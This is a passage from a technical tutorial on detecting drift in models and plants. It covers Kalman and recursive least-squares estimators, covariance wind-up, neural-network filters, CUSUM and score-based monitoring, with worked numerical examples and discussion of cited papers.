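Return to one coefficient with φ = 1, and let the noise variance R be 1. The new P then equals K. Once the filter has settled, M = K + Q, and substituting this into K = M/(M + 1) gives

K² + QK − Q = 0, so K = (√(Q² + 4Q) − Q) / 2

The table gives the result for two drift variances. The time constant is the number of observations the estimate needs to cover 63 percent of the distance to a new value. The last three columns show the average time the estimate takes to move three standard errors after a jump of the given size.

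| Q | Gain | Time constant | Standard error | Jump of 3 | Jump of 1 | Jump of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 10 | 0.31 | 4 | 26 | never |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 100 | 0.10 | 11 | 36 | 92 |

The fast filter is better for large jumps but useless for small ones, which are hidden by the noise in its estimates. When the drift variance Q is small, the gain is close to √Q and the standard error is close to the fourth root of Q. Halving the standard error therefore requires a Q sixteen times smaller, which makes the filter four times slower.

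The standard error comes from measurement noise and from lagging behind a moving coefficient. In the first row, noise contributes 0.050 of the 0.095 error variance and lag contributes 0.045. A higher gain would reduce the lag but let in more noise.

These standard errors hold only if Q is right. If an operator sets Q to 0.0001 but the coefficient drifts with a variance of 0.01, the filter still reports a standard error of 0.10, when the true one is 0.71. The filter calculates P from Q, R and the inputs, without using the prediction errors. An operator can use those errors to check Q, though. In this example their variance should be V = 1.01 but is actually 1.51, and a few hundred observations would be enough to detect the excess. Stenlund and Gustafsson regard a correct Q as unrealistic. Engineers often choose Q just to get a suitable time constant, and P then has no meaning as a covariance.

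The correction K·e also grows in proportion to the error, without limit, so one faulty reading that is off by 100 moves the fast filter's estimate by 9.5. Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, proves that the ordinary Kalman filter has no protection against outliers and develops a reweighted one that does and requires a similar amount of computation. The reweighting protects a monitor from faulty readings, but it may also discount the first observation after a real jump, which looks like an outlier too.

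### Covariance wind-up

The most notorious failure of these estimators begins when the inputs carry little new information. In the building whose cooling load depends on an east and a west thermometer, with a = 0.4, b = 1.4 and a noise variance of 1, the operator estimates a and b from hourly readings with λ = 0.99. After a sunny spell, she knows a − b to within a standard error of 0.04. The two thermometers then agree throughout six overcast weeks, so no reading carries any information about a − b. The estimator still discounts the old readings, dividing the variance of its estimate of a − b by 0.99 every hour, and after 1,000 readings the standard error has grown to 6.8. Meanwhile the estimates hardly move and the predictions stay good, so the operator sees no sign of trouble.

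Then the sun comes out a little and the thermometers show 20.5 and 19.5 degrees. The measured load is 1 kilowatt above the prediction, which is ordinary noise. The estimate of a jumps from 0.4 to 1.32, and the estimate of b falls from 1.4 to 0.48. Before the overcast weeks, the same error would have moved each by 0.0005. If the east wall is at 30 degrees and the west wall at 20 in the next hour, the estimator predicts 49 kilowatts, but the true load is 40.

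Control engineers call this *wind-up*. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) links it to missing excitation, meaning data that don't keep informing every direction in parameter space. Exponential forgetting behaves well with excitation, but its stability is hard to guarantee without it. A Kalman filter with a constant Q also winds up, but more slowly, because it adds a fixed amount of variance at each step instead of multiplying the existing variance. If a controller acts on the estimates, the plant can become temporarily unstable. Schlor and colleagues say their triggered updates avoid such "bursting".

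Wind-up is harmful because the large gain amplifies noise. It usually does little harm when an operator estimates θ from the model's own predictions and sets R close to zero, because those predictions contain no measurement noise. Wind-up is therefore mainly a problem when estimating the parameters of the plant or of a model with noisy outputs.

Stenlund and Gustafsson survey the remedies. *Selective forgetting* keeps the eigenvalues of P between a floor and a ceiling. *Regularisation* adds a fixed positive definite matrix to the inverse of P, so that P cannot grow without limit. A method that Hägglund published in 1983 discards old information only in the direction of the incoming data, and the variable-direction forgetting of Goel and colleagues rests on the same idea. Stenlund and Gustafsson's own proposal is to pick a target covariance P* and set

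Q(t) = P*φφᵀP* / (R + φᵀP*φ)

This Q equals the uncertainty that the current observation would remove if P were at its target, P*. Each observation therefore adds about as much uncertainty as it removes, and a direction without data receives none. In the overcast building, when P* is a multiple of the identity matrix, Q is zero along (1, −1), so the variance of a − b does not change.

One simulation, modelled on the valves between industrial flotation tanks, fitted an intercept and a slope to 200 samples. The input hardly varied around samples 75 and 175. The ordinary Kalman filter's covariance P grew at both points, while selective forgetting and the new method limited its growth. But when the slope changed at sample 75, these two filters were slow to follow. Adding a change test (a rule that raises an alarm when prediction errors accumulate) helped a good deal. The alarm came one sample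 after the change, and the filter then multiplied the slope's variance by ten and caught up faster.

For a monitor, the drawback of these remedies is that they hide uncertainty. After six overcast weeks the operator doesn't know whether a − b is still −1.0, yet the filter holds its standard error at 0.04. The growing P described her uncertainty fairly, although it was a poor basis for a gain. It would be sensible to calculate both matrices, using the bounded one to set the gain and the growing one to decide what to report. A warning that takes less computation is the ratio of P's largest to its smallest singular value, which Goel and colleagues recommend as a running test of excitation.

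Lai and Bernstein give conditions under which such remedies work. They write forgetting in general as subtracting a matrix from the inverse of P at each step, and they show how ten published variants fit this scheme. When the true parameters are constant and there is no noise, the estimates converge to them exponentially if the subtracted matrix has no negative eigenvalues, P stays above a fixed floor, P after forgetting stays below a fixed ceiling, and the inputs are bounded and persistently exciting. If the parameters instead keep moving by bounded amounts, and the outputs and regressors both have bounded noise, the error does not go to zero but eventually stays within a bound that can be calculated.

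### From linear models to neural networks

A neural network's output f(x, θ) is not a weighted sum of its parameters, but it is close to one for small changes:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + Hᵀ(θ − θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights, and H is the gradient of the output with respect to them, computed by backpropagation. The *extended Kalman filter* replaces φ with H, which it recalculates at every step, and leaves the rest of the recursion unchanged.

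In the network with one hidden unit, w₂·max(0, w₁·x), the filter can track the output without recovering the weights. At w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the output is 6 and H is (3, 2). If someone raises w₂ to 3.1, the output becomes 6.2. With equal uncertainty about both weights and negligible noise, the filter spreads the correction in proportion to H and estimates the weights as 2.046 and 3.031. Their product is about 6.2, so the filter gets the output right but both weights wrong. Later inputs can't correct the weights, because the data determine only their product. The filter's covariance will also wind up along (2, −3), the direction that rescales the weights without changing the output, however varied the inputs are.

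The linear approximation is less accurate for larger changes. If w₂ doubles to 6, the first update gives 3.38 and 3.92, whose product is 13.3 instead of 12. In a case this simple, later observations correct the overshoot. In a large network, a jump may put the weights so far from θ̂ that H points in an unhelpful direction.

The size of P is a more immediate obstacle. Like the Fisher information matrix, P has one entry for every pair of weights, so for the network with 795,010 weights it would have 632 billion entries and take up about 2.5 terabytes at 32 bits per entry.

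### Updating only some of the weights

Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, reduce the computation by updating only a few weights for each new observation. Their Subset Extended Kalman Filter calculates the gradient of the loss for that observation and selects the weights with the largest gradients, for example the top 5 percent. It then runs the Kalman update on those weights and the matching rows and columns of P. Another version selects every weight whose gradient exceeds a threshold set during training. Hammond and colleagues expect this to work when the plant changes slowly and keeps its structure, because a small adjustment to the network should then be enough.

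They tested the filter on four simulated plants and compared it with fine-tuning, which retrains the current weights on recent data whenever the error exceeds a limit. The table gives the mean absolute error for the first plant and the mean squared error on standardised data for the other three.

| Plant and change | Weights | No updates | Fine-tuning, all weights | Filter, all weights | Filter, top 5% |
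|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable system | 41 | 0.122 | 0.0028 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Chemical reactor, reaction rate rises | 419 | 0.736 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Diabetic patient, insulin sensitivity falls | 1,574 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| Refinery unit, valve leak | 9,247 | 1.08 | 0.196 | 0.198 | 0.209 |
| Refinery unit, higher pressure drop | 9,247 | 58.4 | 0.300 | 0.445 | 0.342 |
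| Refinery unit, fouled heat exchanger | 9,247 | 0.779 | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.174 |
| Refinery unit, weaker condenser | 9,247 | 0.228 | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Refinery unit, drifting flow sensor | 9,247 | 0.200 | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.167 |

The filter is effective at keeping a model accurate. On the one-variable system, it reduced the error more than a hundredfold, even when it changed only one weight per step, and an update took 1 to 2 milliseconds, compared with 33 for fine-tuning. On the refinery unit, it always took less than 0.8 seconds, while fine-tuning all the weights took 0.8 to 3.2 seconds.

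The evidence that updating only a subset of the weights is enough is weaker. For the reactor, the errors with all weights, the top 5 percent and the top 1 percent agree to five digits, as do their confidence intervals, which would be unlikely if the three runs had updated different weights. For the diabetic patient, updating the top 5 percent gave 2.7 times the error of the full filter, though a figure caption in the paper describes the loss from using subsets as insignificant. This case is also weak evidence about drift. The patient's insulin sensitivity fell from 0.5 to 0.3 over the year, yet the untouched model's error of 0.060 was no worse than its 0.061 on validation data from before the change, so the filter must have been improving a mediocre fit. On the refinery unit, updating the top 5 percent did nearly as well as updating all the weights, and in one case better, but it shortened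 each update by only about a fifth.

In the last row, a flow sensor was drifting while the plant stayed the same, and the filter adjusted the network to predict the sensor's false readings. Hammond and colleagues point this out and advise operators to combine updating with fault detection.

### Low-rank filters

Another way to save memory is to keep all the weights and simplify the matrix. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues, 2023) approximates the inverse of P by a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank one, which is built from a few long vectors. With ten such vectors, the network with 795,010 weights would need about 8.7 million numbers instead of 632 billion. The computation per step grows linearly with the number of weights. The paper reports that the filter learns from fewer observations than methods based on stochastic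 variational inference, adapts faster when the data change and has no step size to tune.

Duran-Martin's thesis covers two filters related to this one. One confines the weights to a subspace chosen during a warm-up phase, and the other combines such a subspace with the parameters of the last layer. All three were designed to predict well, but a filter that predicts well can still be unreliable for identifying which weights have changed, because the approximation discards most of the covariances between them.

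### Following a plant and watching a model

All these network filters are meant to change a model so that it keeps up with its plant. Hammond and colleagues study concept drift, and the filter is designed to respond to it with parameter drift. The operator can read the new weights directly but can't tell from them what happened to the plant. Hammond and colleagues stress that a network's parameters have neither the values nor the meaning of the physical ones. In the sensor case, the weights changed although the physical parameters did not.

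A monitor of someone else's model cannot change the parameters θ and must infer them from the model's predictions. Network symmetries and uninformative inputs limit what it can recover, as they do for any method that works from outputs. The Kalman filter shows these limits, because its covariance P stays large in directions the data don't constrain, but it cannot supply the missing information.

The problem becomes much easier if the operator knows in what way the weights are likely to change. Suppose they can move only along a few known directions d₁, d₂, …, for example the differences between earlier versions of the model:

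θ = θ₀ + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

The monitor then has to estimate only the distances g₁, g₂, …. Each distance has its own regressor, Hᵀd₁, Hᵀd₂, …, and with three directions P is a 3 × 3 matrix no matter how many weights the network has. The monitor would not estimate a change along any other direction, though such a change might still cause prediction errors that no combination of the distances can explain.

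### Analogue memory

Some analogue chips come close to the ideal case of a single direction. Phase-change memory stores each weight as the conductance of a small volume of glassy material, which goes on settling after the chip has been programmed. Its conductance G then falls roughly as a power of time:

G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where t₀ is the time of the first reading and ν is the decay exponent. If every cell has the same exponent, the weights all shrink by one shared factor g = (t/t₀)^(−ν). Take ν = 0.05 as an illustration, with the first reading one minute after programming. The weights are down to 81 percent of their original size after an hour, 70 percent after a day, 59 percent after a month and 52 percent after a year. This is parameter drift in its purest form, since nobody has edited the weights and the plant plays no part.

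To measure g, the operator records the outputs r of one layer for a set of test inputs at evaluation. Later she applies the same inputs and reads the outputs z, which should equal g·r plus noise. Least squares gives

ĝ = Σ rz / Σ r²

This is the one-coefficient estimator with r as its regressor. She chooses the inputs, so she can ensure enough excitation. If the noise is 5 percent of a typical output, she can estimate g to within half a percent from 100 test inputs. Dividing the layer's outputs by ĝ then corrects for the shared loss.

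Whether this improves the network's answers depends partly on its biases. Multiplying all the final scores by the same positive factor doesn't change which is highest, so a classifier without biases may lose no accuracy even before compensation. But a bias held in digital memory doesn't shrink. Suppose a layer answers "yes" when its weighted sum exceeds 1.5, and the sum for some input falls from 2.0 to 1.39 after a day. The answer changes to "no", and dividing by 0.695 restores both the sum and the right answer. In a network of several layers, the operator has to measure and correct each layer separately, because the biases between them prevent the losses from combining into a single factor.

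A random walk with constant Q would model this drift poorly, because the drift is fast in the first hour and very slow after a month. It is better to estimate ν. Taking logarithms gives ln g = −ν·ln(t/t₀), which is linear in the single constant ν, so recursive least squares without forgetting is the right method. The estimate can also be used to forecast later drift. If the first day's measurements give ν = 0.05, the factor should be 0.59 after a month. A measured value of 0.55 would be well outside measurement error and would suggest that something other than ordinary settling had changed the weights.

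In real cells, the exponent ν varies from cell to cell. If its standard deviation is 0.01, individual weights scatter around the shared factor by 7 percent after a day and 13 percent after a year. Dividing by ĝ cannot remove this scatter, but the operator can detect it from the test inputs, because the residuals z − ĝ·r grow larger than read noise can explain. Once the residuals are too large to tolerate, the operator has to rewrite the cells from a stored copy of θ₀.

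## Testing whether a change is real

Measurement noise moves a parameter's estimate with every reading, even when the parameter is constant. A monitor therefore needs a rule for deciding when the estimate has moved further than noise would explain. Prediction errors and scores need the same kind of rule, because they also fluctuate around zero when the parameter is constant. The choice of which quantity to monitor matters, because a change can shift the average score while leaving the average prediction error at zero.

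### The distance between an estimate and a stored model

Let ĉ be a Kalman filter's estimate of the coefficients, P its covariance and c* the values in the stored model. The standard test compares the gap between ĉ and c* with the filter's own uncertainty:

D² = (ĉ − c*)ᵀ P⁻¹ (ĉ − c*)

With one coefficient, D is the number of standard errors between the estimate and the stored value. With several, D (the *Mahalanobis distance*) also accounts for correlation between their errors. Suppose the standard errors for the motor's a and b are 0.01 and 0.05, with a correlation of −0.95 because the motor rarely changes speed. If the estimate of a is 0.01 above its stored value and the estimate of b is 0.05 below, D² is only 1.0, because the two differences nearly cancel in the predictions. If both estimates are above their stored values by those amounts, D² is 40. Testing each coefficient separately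 would not distinguish the two cases, since every difference is one standard error.

If the stored values are correct and the estimation errors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coefficient. For D² to exceed the threshold h only 1 percent of the time, h must be 9.2 for two coefficients and 37.6 for twenty. Schlor and colleagues base their method, *event-triggered learning*, on this test. The system keeps the stored model fixed until D² exceeds h and only then gathers data for a new one. They prove that if the stored model is exactly right, the probability of a trigger is at most the chosen level α. For slightly nonlinear plants, they suggest setting the filter's noise variance above its real value, which reduces false alarms but also makes the test less sensitive.

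What an alarm means depends on the data and on the comparison.

| Outputs given to the filter | Stored values c* | An alarm is evidence that |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speeds | θ₀ | the motor has changed since the evaluation |
| Measured speeds | current θ | the motor and the model no longer match |
| The model's predictions | θ₀ | the model's parameters have changed |

The first row assumes that θ₀ fitted the motor at evaluation. Event-triggered learning uses the comparison in the second row. Its stored model stays the same between updates, so its alarms indicate concept drift.

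### What a passed test guarantees

A model that passes the test may still be wrong. Write c for the true coefficients and ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v measured in the same units as D. Passing means that ‖ĉ − c*‖ ≤ √h. The filter's error satisfies ‖ĉ − c‖ ≤ √h with probability 1 − α. When both hold, the triangle inequality gives

‖c* − c‖ ≤ ‖c* − ĉ‖ + ‖ĉ − c‖ ≤ 2√h, so ‖c* − c‖² ≤ 4h

The bound that Schlor and colleagues give for the squared distance, √2·h, is too small. With one coefficient and α at 1 percent, √h is 2.58 standard errors. The estimate may lie 2.58 standard errors above the stored value, and the true value another 2.58 above the estimate. The model then passes the test although its stored value is off by 5.15 standard errors, while their bound would allow at most 3.06.

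A model that is wrong by more than 2√h passes any single test with probability at most α. The probability that a passing model is accurate is different, because it also depends on how often models go wrong.

Because the bound is in standard errors, it allows large differences when the data are poor. In the building with two thermometers, the standard error of a − b grew to 6.8 during six overcast weeks. A stored value of a − b could then differ from the estimate by 17 and still pass, although the true value is −1.0.

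### Probing only after an alarm

In event-triggered learning, the motor is normally run by a *model predictive controller*, which uses the stored model to plan inputs a few steps ahead, applies the first and then plans again. When D² exceeds h, the controller starts an experiment by adding ν·trace(P) to the objective it minimises. Here trace(P) is the sum of the variances the filter expects after the planned inputs, and ν sets the weight of that sum. The controller then chooses voltages that reveal the uncertain coefficients, while keeping the voltage and the motor's state within their limits. Once the uncertainty is small enough, the filter's estimate becomes the new stored model and normal control resumes. Schlor and colleagues acknowledge that the controller has to plan the experiment with a model that has just failed the test.

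The simulated system is a DC motor that turns a load through a gearbox and an elastic shaft. The model has 20 coefficients, and each run lasts 3,000 steps of 0.1 seconds. The load's inertia starts at 20 times the motor's, rises to 22 times at step 1,000 and falls to 19 times at step 2,000. D² crossed the threshold shortly after each change and at no other time, and each alarm triggered a 200-step experiment. The table compares the average squared error of the stored coefficients, in thousandths, with that of two alternatives.

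| Period | Event-triggered learning | Updates at every step | No updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 4.36 | 3.20 | 7.12 |
| Excluding the experiments | 1.07 | 3.32 | 6.58 |

Outside the experiments, event-triggered learning had about a third of the error of continuous updating, whose estimates fluctuated with the noise. It also kept the motor within its limits, which both alternatives slightly exceeded. But continuous updating was more accurate over the whole run, because event-triggered learning keeps using the old model until the experiment ends. The two rows imply an average error of about 26 during the experiments. The second change caused especially large errors because the stored model had just adapted to an inertia of 22, which was further from the new value of 19 than the original model's inertia was.

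This result comes from a single simulated machine with a truly linear plant. Schlor and colleagues also set the filter's drift covariance Q using their knowledge of which coefficients a change of load could affect. An operator facing an unexpected fault wouldn't have that knowledge.

### Repeated tests

The theorem about false alarms covers a single test, but the algorithm runs the test at every step. If successive tests were independent, a test with a 1 percent false alarm rate would have a 50 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm within 69 readings and a 99 percent chance within 460. At ten readings a second, that is about 7 seconds and 46 seconds.

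Successive filter estimates share most of their data, so false alarms come in clusters and the first usually takes longer to arrive. A filter that allows for drift also overstates its uncertainty while the coefficient is constant. For the one-coefficient filter with Q = 0.0001, P is 0.0100, but the actual error variance without drift is 0.0050. The statistic in a nominal 1 percent test then exceeds its threshold on only about 0.03 percent of readings. Both effects may help explain why the simulated motor ran without false alarms, but neither prevents them in a long deployment.

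An operator can instead spread a fixed probability of false alarm over the whole deployment. If the test at reading t uses a level of 0.006/t², the levels add up to just under 1 percent however long the monitor runs. But the test becomes less sensitive with each reading. By the thousandth, the level is 6 in a billion, and an estimate must be almost six standard errors away to cause an alarm. Operators of most industrial monitors accept some false alarms and control the average time between them.

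### The cumulative sum

The cumulative-sum test, or *CUSUM*, does this for prediction errors. Suppose healthy errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and a fault would shift their mean to μ. The log-likelihood ratio for one error e, faulty against healthy, is

s = −(e − μ)²/(2σ²) + e²/(2σ²) = (μ/σ²)·(e − μ/2)

If the fault began at reading k, the evidence for it is the sum of s from k until now. Nobody knows k, so the monitor uses the value of k that gives the largest sum. One line of arithmetic per reading is enough to find it:

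S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + s(t))

Whenever S would become negative, the earlier readings are evidence against a fault, so the monitor discards them and resets S to zero. It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

For a shift of one standard deviation, μ = σ and s = e/σ − ½. The average step is −½ before the change and +½ after it. After the change, the sum takes about 5/½ = 10 readings to reach a threshold of 5.

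The mean time between false alarms is also at least about 148 readings. In a healthy system, the likelihood ratio eˢ averages 1, because averaging it over healthy readings gives the total probability of the faulty distribution. The running product of these ratios therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Starting from 1, it has at most a 1 in e⁵ chance, or about 1 in 148, of ever reaching the alarm level of e⁵. Each return of S to zero starts a new attempt, so a false alarm takes at least about 148 attempts on average, and each attempt takes at least one reading. A closer approximation for bell-shaped errors gives a mean of about 940 readings.

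Raising the threshold by 1 multiplies the guaranteed average time between false alarms by 2.7 and adds only two readings to the detection delay. At ten readings a second, a threshold of 13.7 guarantees an average of at least a day between false alarms, with a delay of about 28 readings, or less than three seconds.

CUSUM also detects a shift in far fewer readings than a threshold on single readings with the same false-alarm rate. For the motor fault that shifted errors by −1.2, twice their standard deviation, an alarm at any error beyond 2.4 in either direction took 44 readings on average to detect the fault and gave a false alarm every 26 minutes. Two CUSUMs, one for each direction, need about six readings for the same false-alarm rate. These figures assume independent errors. If a slowly varying disturbance makes neighbouring errors similar, the sum can climb for long stretches without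 any fault, and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) traces CUSUM to a 1954 paper by Page. The paper adds that machine-learning researchers know it as the Page-Hinkley test and usually set it up differently. Quality engineers measure shifts from a target or from the average of a healthy reference period, while drift-detection methods mostly use the average of all data so far. A running average partly follows a slow drift, which hides some of it. A monitor meant to detect departures from an evaluation should therefore keep measuring shifts from the evaluation's average.

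The same test works on other kinds of data if the operator can write down two likelihoods. Franck and colleagues apply it to *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates at which events occur. Under their healthy hypothesis, an event with forecast p happens with probability p. Under the alternative, its probability is p shifted or stretched on the log-odds scale, for example by doubling the odds. The monitor needs only forecasts and outcomes, so it also works for a customer who cannot see the model's weights.

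A fixed threshold would give an uneven false-alarm rate, because outcomes vary much more around a forecast of 0.5 than around one of 0.99. At every step, the program therefore simulates 5,000 outcomes from the current forecasts, adds their log-likelihood ratios to the simulated sums that have not yet crossed the threshold, and sets the new threshold at the chosen upper quantile of the results. With a false-alarm probability of 0.005 per step, false alarms should be 200 steps apart on average. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, the average was 205 to 234 steps. When the real odds were double the forecast odds, the alarm came after an average of 37 steps with one outcome per step and 20 steps with three.

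An alarm based on prediction errors or calibration doesn't show whether the model or the process has changed.

### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM requires the operator to choose the shift size μ in advance. If she tunes it to a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is 0.4 standard deviations, the average step is still −0.1. The sum then reaches a threshold of 13.7 only through a chance run of high readings, and detection takes about 770 readings on average.

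The *generalised likelihood ratio* test also estimates the size of the shift. For the last n errors, with average ē, the best-fitting shift is ē itself. Substituting μ = ē into the sum of s gives

n·ē² / (2σ²)

and the monitor uses the largest value over all n. Ten errors that average one standard deviation and 40 that average half of one both give 5. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations now reaches 13.7 after about 170 readings. However, the test considers more explanations, so it needs a somewhat higher threshold for the same false-alarm rate, and the e^h guarantee doesn't apply. It also has to recompute the ratio for many values of n at each step, so in practice engineers limit n to a recent window.

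The same idea works when a fault changes coefficients instead of adding a constant error. If the gap between the plant's coefficients and the model's is δ, the expected error is φᵀδ, which varies with the inputs φ. Least squares gives the best-fitting δ̂ over the last n readings, and the log-likelihood ratio becomes

½ · δ̂ᵀ (Σ φφᵀ) δ̂ / σ²

Since σ²(Σφφᵀ)⁻¹ is the covariance of δ̂, this is half of D², calculated from the window alone. A test on prediction errors that takes the inputs into account is therefore also a test on parameters. It differs from the test in event-triggered learning mainly because it searches for the time of the change, which stops older readings from diluting the evidence. δ̂ also indicates which coefficients have changed, though weighing it against other explanations is a separate problem.

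### Monitoring the score

Suppose the motor alternates between running forwards at 120 radians per second on 24 volts and backwards at −120 on −24 volts. If bearing wear lowers a by 0.01, the prediction error is −1.2 forwards and +1.2 backwards. These errors average to zero, so a CUSUM for a constant shift doesn't detect the change. The scores don't cancel, because each error is multiplied by its corresponding input, and the speed component is −400 in both directions.

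For a linear model with coefficients c*, the score is φe/σ². If the real relation has moved to c* + δ, the error is φᵀδ plus noise, and so

average score = average of φφᵀδ/σ² = F·δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. The average is zero when the fitted relation still holds and moves away from zero when it changes, unless δ lies in a direction about which the data carry no information. For nonlinear models the formula is approximately true for small changes. Multiplying the average score by F⁻¹ recovers δ, provided that the inverse exists. It doesn't exist for the motor at steady speed, because the inputs lack excitation.

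Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, proposed monitoring this average to detect concept drift. They argue that monitors based on error rates can miss real changes. Suppose a lender's model gives salaried and self-employed applicants an 80 percent chance of repaying, but the true figures later become 90 percent for salaried applicants and 70 percent for the self-employed, with equal numbers in both groups. The model still predicts repayment for everyone and is still wrong 20 percent of the time. A calibration test would also miss the change, because 80 percent of those with a forecast of 80 percent do repay. But if the model has a parameter for each group, one score component becomes positive on average and the other negative, so the monitor can detect the change and the lender can set better terms.

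Their procedure first checks the training data for drift, then fits the model to one part of the stable data and calculates scores on the rest. Keeping the two parts separate matters because a model fits its own training data unusually well, which would make the threshold too low. The monitor smooths the scores with an exponentially weighted moving average,

z(t) = λ·score(t) + (1 − λ)·z(t−1)

and measures how far z lies from its reference value with a distance of the same form as D², here called T². The alarm threshold is the value that T² exceeds on stable data as rarely as the operator wishes.

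A change in the inputs alone should not cause an alarm if the model is exactly right, because its average score is then zero at every input. Learned models are only approximately right, so the average may shift when new inputs lie where the fit is poor. As with prediction errors, an altered θ also shifts the average if the monitor computes scores at the current weights. To test for parameter drift alone, an operator can compute scores at a stored copy of θ₀ and use the deployed model's outputs in place of real outcomes.

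### A simulated metal printer

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) applies score monitoring to a simulation of directed energy deposition, in which a laser melts metal to build a part in layers. A network with 796,594 parameters predicts the temperature and depth of the pool of molten metal, and a controller uses the predictions to set the laser's power.

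The network's training loss is not an exact likelihood, so its average gradient may not be zero even when the process is healthy. The monitor therefore compares new gradients with a measured reference average. Chen and colleagues used 3,000 healthy readings to estimate the average and spread of the gradients, and another 3,000 to set a threshold that T² should exceed once in 10,000 readings. They set λ to 0.02, so the moving average covers roughly the last 50 readings.

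The simulated material began to change from stainless steel towards a carbon steel at step 2,000. The proportion of the new steel rose every 40 steps and reached 7.3 percent at step 2,200. The alarm came 239 steps (about 8.5 seconds) after the change began, shortly before the temperature clearly left its target. In a second run, where the controller also had to keep the pool's depth within limits, the alarm took about 300 steps. After each alarm, the system retrained the network on 300 new readings and replaced the old version only if the new one predicted a further 50 readings significantly better. In the first run, this gave an average temperature error of 34.7 kelvin, compared with 56.5 kelvin for a network that was never retrained.

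The first run also raised an alarm at step 4,871, although the material had not changed again. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the nozzle rising beyond the heights on which the network had just been retrained. The alarm was useful because retraining improved the predictions, but anyone who took it as evidence of another change in the metal would have been wrong.

A smaller experiment with a two-variable system shows that the threshold can be unreliable after retraining. The monitor detected the first change within 7 steps in all 30 runs, then recalibrated on the retrained network using only 700 readings. When retraining changed only small add-on matrices, the recalibrated monitor gave false alarms in 3 of 30 runs and missed no changes. Retraining only the last layer led to false alarms in 23 runs. Retraining all the weights led to false alarms in 7 runs and a missed second change in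 9. Chen and colleagues describe their threshold as a reference, not a strict guarantee of the false-alarm rate.

### Scores in large networks

The main objection to score monitoring, raised by Franck and colleagues, is that it is "less practical" for black-box models with hundreds or thousands of parameters or more, which may have no meaning in the problem at hand. Chen and colleagues reply that monitoring the last layer is enough, as Zhang and colleagues had suggested. For the printer, they added a final linear layer that initially passes its inputs through unchanged, and monitored only that layer's gradients. A monitoring step took 7.5 milliseconds on average, well within the 35.5 milliseconds between control decisions.

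This largely answers the objection about computing time, but the covariance is still hard to estimate. In the two-variable experiment, the added layer had 3,600 weights, and the monitor had only 200 readings to estimate how their gradients vary together. A full covariance matrix estimated from so few readings has no inverse. Chen and colleagues kept only its diagonal, which ignores correlations. In a separate comparison on a small regression problem, the diagonal version detected drift sooner and gave fewer false alarms than the full matrix.

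"Sufficient" is also too strong. The last layer's score is the prediction error times the values h that enter the layer, so its average stays at zero if the new errors are uncorrelated with every entry of h. Suppose a model predicts y = x, its last layer receives x and a constant, and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the real relation becomes y = x + ½(x² − 1), the error and the error times x both average zero. The average score, which the test is meant to track, therefore doesn't move, although the prediction is wrong by 1.5 at x = 2. T² may still rise because the scores vary more.

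The objection about meaning is also still valid. Chen and colleagues say they have not yet shown how to diagnose which part of a process has changed, and the weights of an added layer have no physical interpretation. Score monitoring requires access to gradients or internal values, which a customer of a closed model lacks.

### Changes large enough to matter

With more data, all these tests also become more likely to raise an alarm over a change that barely affects the model's predictions. Their healthy hypothesis is that the motor has not changed at all, but every real motor changes slightly. If the standard error of a is 0.0001, wear that lowers a by 0.0005 is five standard errors and sets off the alarm. At 120 radians per second, that wear changes the prediction by only 0.06, a tenth of the noise.

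A test for *relevant changes* instead uses the hypothesis that the change is no larger than some tolerance Δ. For one coefficient with standard error SE, the operator raises an alarm only when

|ĉ − c*| > Δ + 2.58·SE

If the true change is within Δ, then by the triangle inequality the alarm requires an estimation error of more than 2.58 standard errors, which happens at most 1 percent of the time. With a tolerance Δ of 0.005, which amounts to 0.6 radians per second at 120, and a standard error of 0.0005, the threshold is 0.005 + 2.58 × 0.0005, or about 0.0063. More data lowers the threshold toward 0.005 but never below it. The formula controls the false-alarm rate of a single test, so a monitor that repeats the test at every step still needs a sequential threshold.

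In a CUSUM, the operator chooses μ to set how large a change matters. Franck and colleagues recommend the smallest departure that would be important to detect quickly, and note that earlier work on surgical outcomes used a doubling or halving of the odds. This choice alone does not prevent alarms on trivial changes. At ten readings a second, the CUSUM tuned to one standard deviation with a threshold of 13.7 gives false alarms about six days apart when there is no shift. A harmless bias of 0.2 standard deviations shortens the interval to a little over an hour.

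The remedy is to treat that bias as healthy. The log-likelihood ratio between a shift of 1 and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations is

s = 0.8 · (e/σ − 0.6)

The guarantee of at least a day between false alarms holds again for errors with any constant bias up to 0.2, but the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from about 28 readings to about 43.

Tolerating small changes is risky when the reference moves. Event-triggered learning and the printer's monitor both adopt a new reference after each update, so a long series of updates can take θ far from θ₀ even if each one differs too little from the last to cause an alarm. An operator who relies on the original evaluation therefore also needs a test against the fixed reference θ₀.

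## Weighing several models of what has changed

An alarm from a change test doesn't identify the cause. If the prediction errors for the motor have shifted, the operator still has to find out whether the bearings have worn, the speed sensor has slipped or someone has altered the model. *Multiple-model adaptive estimation* compares such explanations by running one filter for each hypothesis in parallel and giving each hypothesis a probability that depends on how well its filter predicts. The set of filters, called a *model bank*, can detect concept drift, parameter drift or both, depending on which hypotheses the operator includes and which outputs she records.

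### One filter for each hypothesis

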